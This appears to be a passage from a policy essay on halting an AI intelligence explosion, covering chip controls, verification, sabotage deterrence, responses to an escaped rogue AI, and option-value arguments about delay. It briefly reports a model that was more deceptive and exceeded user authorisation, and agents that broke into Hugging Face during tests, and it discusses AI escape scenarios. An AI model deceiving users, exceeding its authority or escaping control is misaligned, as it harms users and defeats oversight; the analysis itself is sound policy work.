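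Companies could try to match one another's restraint without a formal agreement. In the autumn OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed what users had authorised. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic hold back its own next top models in response until the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up. Everyone could see whether Anthropic did this, because releases are public. But a company can withhold a model from customers and still use it for the research that drives self-improvement.

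Writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls for shared international standards on when development should slow or stop. He also writes that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until they can do it safely. Neither commitment would mean much unless others could verify compliance.

### Why chips are the main lever

Anyone with access to a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can copy them, and the same goes for research methods. Chips are harder to hide. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments can detect large stocks of chips, count them and deny people access to them. Few companies can make the chips. One Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print the most advanced ones, and TSMC of Taiwan owns most of the factories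 that use those machines to make AI chips.

A data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses roughly 140 megawatts, about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes. It needs a large grid connection and cooling equipment, which satellites can see, and its operator can cut the power. But the same building may run services for hospitals and banks, which officials would hesitate to disrupt. Pausing only particular research jobs, as Chan and colleagues propose, would avoid much of that disruption, provided that operators could tell which jobs to stop.

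Controlling chips is a much better way to stop self-improvement than to eliminate every copy of a model. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty leaves 16 H100 chips unmonitored. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, these would take about 20 years to repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, so nobody could use them to build a frontier model. But their combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory is enough to run a model the size of Kimi K2, an open Chinese model from 2025 whose trillion parameters take up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. A dangerous model of that size might do a lot of harm without ever training a successor.

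### Checking that a rival has stopped

The United States and China would each want proof that the other had stopped, but neither would want to reveal its own models and secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways they might check each other without doing so. One relies on security features built into AI chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, for instance through programmes that protect whistleblowers.

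In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check a training run. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each. The inspectors later choose a stretch of training at random, rerun it on a computer both sides trust, and check that the result matches the next fingerprint. To hide a forbidden run, the developer would have to falsify the record or use chips the inspectors did not know about.

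Several imperfect methods of detecting violations can be reliable when combined. If six methods each had an even chance of catching a violation, and they failed independently, at least one would catch it 98 per cent of the time. But some might fail together. For example, a government that frightened its engineers into silence could defeat all three methods that rely on people, and the other three would catch the violation only 88 per cent of the time.

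Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify rules on AI development that uses thousands of advanced chips. However, many of the necessary devices do not yet exist or have not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them. Governments might also misuse the monitoring equipment to spy on companies or concentrate power.

A ban on automated AI research would be harder to verify than a limit on training. A data centre serving ordinary customers and one running a million AI researchers both generate text from a trained model. Inspectors might have to read the models' output to tell them apart, which companies would be very reluctant to allow. Inspectors would also have to detect cheating quickly. If software progress were ten times as fast as today, someone who cheated undetected for a month would make their software almost five times as efficient.

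### The threat of sabotage

Rivals who cannot agree to stop might still deter one another from continuing. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that no major power would let another gain control of superintelligence, for fear that the rival would dominate it or lose control of the AI and cause a disaster. It could therefore sabotage the rival's project, starting with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, going as far as bombing data centres. If every state expected this, none would make the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction, and think that something like it already exists.

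The proposal has a large advantage over a treaty because it requires little trust. Data centres are big, fragile and hard to defend, and an attacker could delay a project without completely destroying it.

But the comparison with nuclear weapons is weak on timing. A nuclear power retaliates after an unmistakable attack, whereas a state trying to stop a rival from building superintelligence would have to attack first, on the basis of spies' reports about software inside a foreign company. A software intelligence explosion could happen in existing data centres, with no new construction to reveal it. If spies needed three months to be sure, a rival working at ten times today's pace would advance by almost seven doublings in that time. A state afraid of acting too late might attack because of a false alarm, and the victim might treat the attack as the start of a war.

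Sabotage would also only delay an explosion. After one attack, a government could move its chips underground or spread them over many sites, making the next attack harder. The threat of sabotage is probably most useful as a reason to accept inspections, since a state that can prove it is not racing gives its rivals less reason to attack.

### If an AI has already escaped

Everything so far assumes that somebody controls the machines. Michael Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, published in 2025 by the American research organisation RAND, considers three last resorts for governments if an AI has already spread to computers around the world. Governments could shut down the internet, detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, or release other AI systems to hunt the rogue one or compete with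 it for computers.

Shutting down the internet, setting off an electromagnetic pulse and releasing a second AI to hunt the first are all poor options for stopping an intelligence explosion. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks with no central switch, and its designers meant it to keep working when parts of it failed. An electromagnetic pulse could destroy power grids that millions of lives depend on and still leave well-shielded equipment working. An AI built to hunt another would have to be very capable and spread by itself, so governments might end up with two systems they could not control.

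An AI that escaped would not necessarily keep improving itself. If it were scattered across hijacked computers, it might find it hard to train a successor, because training works best on thousands of chips with very fast connections between them. Governments that still controlled the large data centres could slow its progress even if they could not find every copy. By running the war games that Chan and colleagues recommend, officials would at least learn which powers they lacked before they needed them.

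### Two earlier attempts to stop

Biologists stopped some of their own research in the 1970s. They had learned to join DNA from different species, and some worried about accidentally creating a dangerous microbe. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as putting genes from cancer-causing viruses into bacteria. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the risk of each experiment. The US government issued detailed rules the following year and later relaxed them as experience suggested the dangers were smaller than feared.

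As far as anyone knows, scientists respected the moratorium. It was short, it covered only a few kinds of experiment, and those who called for it included leaders of the field. Scientists also had something definite to wait for, and there was not yet a biotechnology industry. In 1977, when laboratories were racing to produce human insulin in bacteria, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of DNA that the government had not yet approved. The public found out months later.

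The Baruch Plan was an attempt to stop states from competing to build nuclear weapons. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or control every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, from uranium mines onwards. The authority would have inspectors, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its atomic bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first, and refused to surrender its veto. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

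Both episodes took between six and eight months. At ten times today's pace of AI research, that would be enough time for more than 13 doublings. Otherwise, AI has something in common with each episode. As in 1974, a few organisations do most of the leading work, and many of their scientists want to slow down. A waiting period for new models would also resemble Berg's moratorium, because it would postpone a particular use and let other research continue.

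But AI companies have far more money at stake than Berg's colleagues did, and the rivalry between the United States and China resembles the one that blocked the Baruch Plan. If both countries stopped today, China might think it was accepting a permanent American lead, and if inspections were not yet working, Americans might think they were giving that lead away. A physical means of stopping does not settle who should give up what first. Negotiators on the Baruch Plan could not agree on that, although uranium mines and enrichment plants were at least as easy to control as chips.

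Two differences from the atomic case give some reason for hope. The Soviet Union was unlikely to accept a plan that would have ended its bomb project while the United States still had the only bombs. China already has advanced AI, so both it and the United States would have something to give up. They also have a reason to cooperate that Stalin and Truman lacked, because an AI, unlike an atomic bomb, could escape from the country that built it.

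### What a halt leaves in place

Even a halt that worked perfectly would leave behind most of what people needed to start again. Thousands of researchers would still know how to build the systems if governments banned the work, and anyone who resumed it would avoid many of the original mistakes.

Model weights would also survive. When OpenAI delayed an open model in July 2025, Altman said that nobody can take weights back once they are out, according to the Greek news site Liberal.gr. Weights a company keeps secret are easier to control, but inspectors could never be certain that nobody had copied them.

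The stock of chips could even grow during a halt. If computing power kept growing at MacAskill and Moorhouse's rate of 2.5-fold a year for two years, developers would restart with about six times as much as they had when they stopped, and progress could jump. To prevent this, a halt would have to limit chip production or place new chips under inspection. A halt could still be worthwhile for the alignment research that Amodei wants time for.

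Open models would be the most immediate problem for a halt. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that the best open models were four months behind the best closed ones. If a halt applied only to the leading companies and open developers kept up their pace, anyone could download models as good as the companies' best for free four months later. Closing the gap might take longer, because some open developers learn from the outputs of closed models and would have nothing new to copy. Lehane expects open models to approach today's frontier in any case.

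The gap also depends on when the halt comes. At today's pace, a model four months behind is less than one doubling behind in efficiency. If the leading companies had been improving their software ten times as fast for those four months, the same lag would be almost nine doublings, and open models would be a much smaller threat. But the companies would then hold models that few people had examined and that were hundreds of times as efficient as anything available outside. A single theft could restart the explosion in a country that had never agreed to stop.

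## How to decide when a mistake cannot be undone

Governments and companies have to choose how fast to develop AI before they know whether an intelligence explosion is possible or whether they could stop one. Waiting seems sensible when a wrong choice might be permanent. In the 1970s, economists used decisions about forests to work out when waiting is right.

### The value of keeping a choice open

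Suppose a government is deciding whether to clear a forest for farming. It knows roughly what the crops would be worth, but not the forest, because nobody has studied most of the species in it. The government can wait and clear the forest next year, but it can't undo the clearing. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that keeping the forest is therefore worth more than a comparison of average costs and benefits suggests. The difference is option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known.

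Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a plan for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they have no dislike of risk. Option value, the value of being able to choose later, therefore does not depend on risk aversion.

Some invented numbers show how this works for AI. A new system brings a benefit of 100 if it is safe and a loss of 600 if it is not, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it is not. Building it now is worth

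0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 30.

That is a gain, so the project seems worth doing. But suppose that waiting a year costs 10 and reveals whether the system is safe. The developer would then build only a safe one, and waiting is worth

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 − 10 = 80.

The advantage of waiting depends on two assumptions, that nobody can repair the failure and that the year teaches the developer something:

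| Situation | Build now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Failure is permanent, and waiting reveals the truth | 30 | 80 |
| People can repair a failure at a cost of 50 | 85 | 80 |
| Failure is permanent, and waiting teaches nothing | 30 | 20 |

In the middle row, the developer does better to risk the mistake and fix it if it happens. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that reversibility is a matter of degree. In this example, building now is better whenever a repair costs less than 100. In the last row, the developer faces the same gamble a year later and has lost 10.

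### Whether waiting would teach anything

No real test is perfectly reliable. If tests passed every safe system but caught only half of the dangerous ones, waiting would be worth 50, still more than building now. Waiting would break even if they caught only one dangerous system in six. Waiting can also make a system safer. Even if the developer learned nothing about this particular system during the year, waiting would be better than building now if it reduced the chance of failure from 10 per cent to less than about 8.6 per cent.

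The case for waiting holds even if tests are fairly poor, but perhaps not in the case Yudkowsky and Soares describe, where no test on a weak AI shows what a strong one will do. Their argument for a halt, though, does not depend on option value. With these numbers, never building the system is better than building it now if the chance of failure is above one in seven.

The case for waiting may disappear, however, if people can learn only by committing themselves, as Charlier shows in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, using the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. Nobody can observe a superintelligence without building one. A limited trial might solve this problem. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models companies deciding whether to adopt AI, finds that a company that waits keeps its options open but learns nothing about its own organisation, whereas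 one that runs a small pilot learns something and can still withdraw. That works for AI research only if the trial stays small, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking part in tests.

Developers who plan to pause only once must choose when. Waiting may help, because stronger models may make safety research more productive and lessons from weak models may be out of date by the time they matter. But a late pause leaves all the earlier models less safe, and the pause itself is more dangerous when the model in the laboratory is more powerful. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models this choice and finds that learning early is best unless stronger AI improves the research and early lessons would have faded. Even then, the gains from a late pause may not outweigh the added danger.

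### A rival who does not wait

Suppose now that a rival might build its own system during the year, and that the rival is careless, with a 30 per cent chance of failure. Everyone shares the benefit if the rival succeeds and the loss if it fails. If the rival builds, the outcome for the developer who waited is worth

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 600 − 10 = −120.

If *q* is the chance that the rival builds, waiting is worth 80 − 200*q*. Building now is worth 30, so waiting is worth less once *q* exceeds 25 per cent.

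If the loss were 6,000 instead of 600, the threshold would rise only to about 32 per cent. No loss, however large, could raise it above a third, because at that point the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent whether the developer builds or waits. Someone who argues for waiting because extinction would be so terrible still has to show that waiting makes extinction less likely.

But the argument for going first rests on two questionable assumptions. The first is that building first stops the rival. If the rival would go ahead anyway, building first only adds a second danger. The other assumption is that the rival is three times as likely to fail. If both were equally careful, waiting would be better unless the rival's chance of building exceeded 83 per cent. Two companies that each thought the other reckless could both make this calculation and build immediately, although they would have waited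 if they had trusted each other's engineers. Outside evaluators could therefore make racing less attractive by showing each company how careful the other is.

### What a delay can destroy

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* identifies two kinds of irreversibility in climate policy. Money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered if warming turns out to be mild, and warming may be permanent if governments delay. Slowing AI could also do permanent harm.

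The most obvious harm of delaying better AI is that people will die of diseases it might have cured. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year (Bostrom 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*). Even a superintelligence would not save all of them, because somebody would have to test and manufacture new treatments. But there are a little over 8 billion people, so reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves about 80 million lives on average. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers that chance by about three-quarters of a point.

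A delay could also let a worse developer take the lead. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, doubt that restricting AI in democracies would make a catastrophe less likely, because authoritarian states would keep developing it. A successful rival might also use its AI to dominate everyone else. In the example, if the rival's success counted as a loss of 200 instead of a gain of 100, waiting would stop being better once the chance of the rival building the AI passed about 12 per cent. Bostrom adds that a pause with an exemption for national security could move the work from companies to armed forces, where fewer people could see it.

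The powers that a government takes to enforce a pause can also be hard to undo. Egypt declared a state of emergency after President Sadat's assassination in October 1981 and kept it until May 2012. Bostrom worries that the inspectors and surveillance needed for a global ban could lead towards totalitarian rule, or that a short moratorium could become permanent. He compares the second danger to a swimmer who resolves to get into cold water but each time decides "not today". Officials may keep extending the pause if those in charge are always young and healthy enough to wait a few more decades. An expiry date would help if legislators had to vote for each extension.

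Bostrom finds it more attractive for the leading developer to pause for safety work while it is ahead, because this pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. It also needs no new state powers. But it lasts only as long as the lead, which he puts at a few months at most.

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid strict rules for now and spend almost without limit on the expertise, information and legal powers they would need to regulate later. They argue that rules are hard to remove and that competent institutions take years to build. This is an argument from option value, since preparation is cheap and leaves governments free to regulate later or not. However, the option is valuable only if governments can use it in time, and an intelligence explosion might give even a well-prepared government only weeks. Governments could also misuse the powers before any emergency arose.

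### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with heart disease considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will eventually be fatal.

Suppose people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise this to 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, building it now increases life expectancy when

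(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. The figure depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If they gained only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. Averages also hide who gains. The same sum would approve of killing 97 people in every 100 so that the other three could live for 1,400 years, because 3 per cent of 1,400 is 42. Bostrom treats it as a starting point and does not recommend accepting such a risk.

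His next model allows for waiting while safety research reduces the danger. Let *p* be the initial chance of catastrophe, *s* the rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. The best delay is

(1/*s*) · ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *s*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)] years,

or zero if this is negative. A 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year justifies a delay of about eight months. If it halves each year, the best delay is about two and a half years. If it falls by only 1 per cent a year, the model recommends building at once, because waiting achieves so little.

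These delays are short in large part because the model simplifies the death rate. Bostrom assumes a constant rate of 2.5 per cent a year before superintelligence, which gives people an average of 40 more years. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.76 per cent of the world's population a year. Most people alive now will die decades from now, so a short delay would cause less than a third as many deaths as the model assumes. With the actual death rate, the formula gives a delay of about 11 years instead of eight months, or somewhat less after allowing for the ageing of today's population.

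Bostrom's practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers should move quickly until they can build a human-level or better system, then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest during the pause, when researchers can study the system itself. In a version of his model with safety tests, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, which is another example of option value. During an intelligence explosion, the pause would have to cover the company's use of the system in its own research as well as use by customers.

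Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* deliberately counts only people who already exist. He notes that his 2003 work, which included future generations, found that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. A reader on LessWrong complained that the new paper assumed away almost all the moral and practical problems and that people would quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. Bostrom answered that concern for existing people may be one part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy, because nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives and a badly run pause could do harm. He also notes that no single date is best for everyone, because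 the sick and the old have more reason to hurry than the young and comfortable.

### Sunstein on precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned option value into a rule for regulators. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) argues that regulators who face an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood should buy an option to prevent it later. The rule does not require a ban, and the option can cost too much. In the example above, waiting is worthwhile only if it costs less than 60.

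Sunstein also proposed special precautions against catastrophe. It is hard to decide how far to take them when nobody can estimate the probabilities, which is called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein considers the maximin rule, which recommends the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates the rule with a choice between an option that brings either $100 or a bullet and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people would take the second if they had no idea of the odds.

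Gardiner, following John Rawls, limits the rule to cases in which nobody has reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care little about what they would give up. He adds that the threat must be realistic. AI arguably meets every condition except the third, since Sunstein thinks eliminating its worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. He also points out that a society that spent all it could on eliminating one uncertain catastrophe might have nothing left for the next, or for harms that are nearly certain. Sunstein would use maximin mainly when one option has a much worse worst case and avoiding it does not require giving up too much.

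If there is a rival, following maximin out of caution could lead a developer to race. In the example, the worst result of building is a loss of 600. If there is any chance that the rival will build, the worst result of waiting is a loss of 610, because the delay adds a loss of 10. Maximin then favors building immediately, even if the rival is very unlikely to build.

Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If people take too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it." This is easy to accept for precautions that a later government can cancel, such as a waiting period for new models, but much harder to accept for permanent surveillance.

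### When one outcome ends all later choice

Expected value is a good guide to gambles that people take many times because the gains and losses tend to even out, but they can't even out after a loss that prevents further gambles. Suppose each of 50 generations of AI has a 1 per cent chance of permanently ending human control. A regulator who assesses one generation at a time might approve every one, but the chance of getting through all 50 is only about 61 per cent. Expected value can account for this danger if the regulator assesses the whole series and counts the loss of all later choices as part of the harm from each failure.

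The size of that loss is much harder to estimate. Some argue that extinction is an infinite loss, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any ordinary benefit. Winter and Bullock accept the logic but reply that AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic that would otherwise destroy humanity. When both choices involve infinite amounts, expected value can't rank them. People can still compare the total chance of an unrecoverable disaster under each choice, but only if they have probabilities. Sunstein sees no basis for choosing among 10, 20, 40 and 60 per cent as the chance that AI does horrific harm within 50 years.

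Averages also equate a certainty that 10 per cent of people will die with a 10 per cent chance that everyone will, because the expected number of deaths is the same. In the first case, the survivors could rebuild and choose differently, but the second might leave no survivors. Bostrom accounts for people's dislike of risking their own lives, which makes his recommended delays somewhat longer, but this does not capture the difference between many separate deaths and the end of humanity.

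One alternative is to limit the total chance of an unrecoverable disaster and then choose the most valuable option within that limit. Sunstein cites experiments in which most people favoured a similar rule for sharing out goods. They wanted the highest average as long as nobody fell below a decent minimum. AI developers should probably not set the limit themselves. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should rationally accept more risk.

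With a ceiling of 5 per cent, the developer in the example could not build now, however large the benefit. Waiting would be acceptable if the careless rival had less than a one-in-six chance of building. Above that, neither choice would meet the ceiling unless somebody persuaded the rival to wait or made its system safer.
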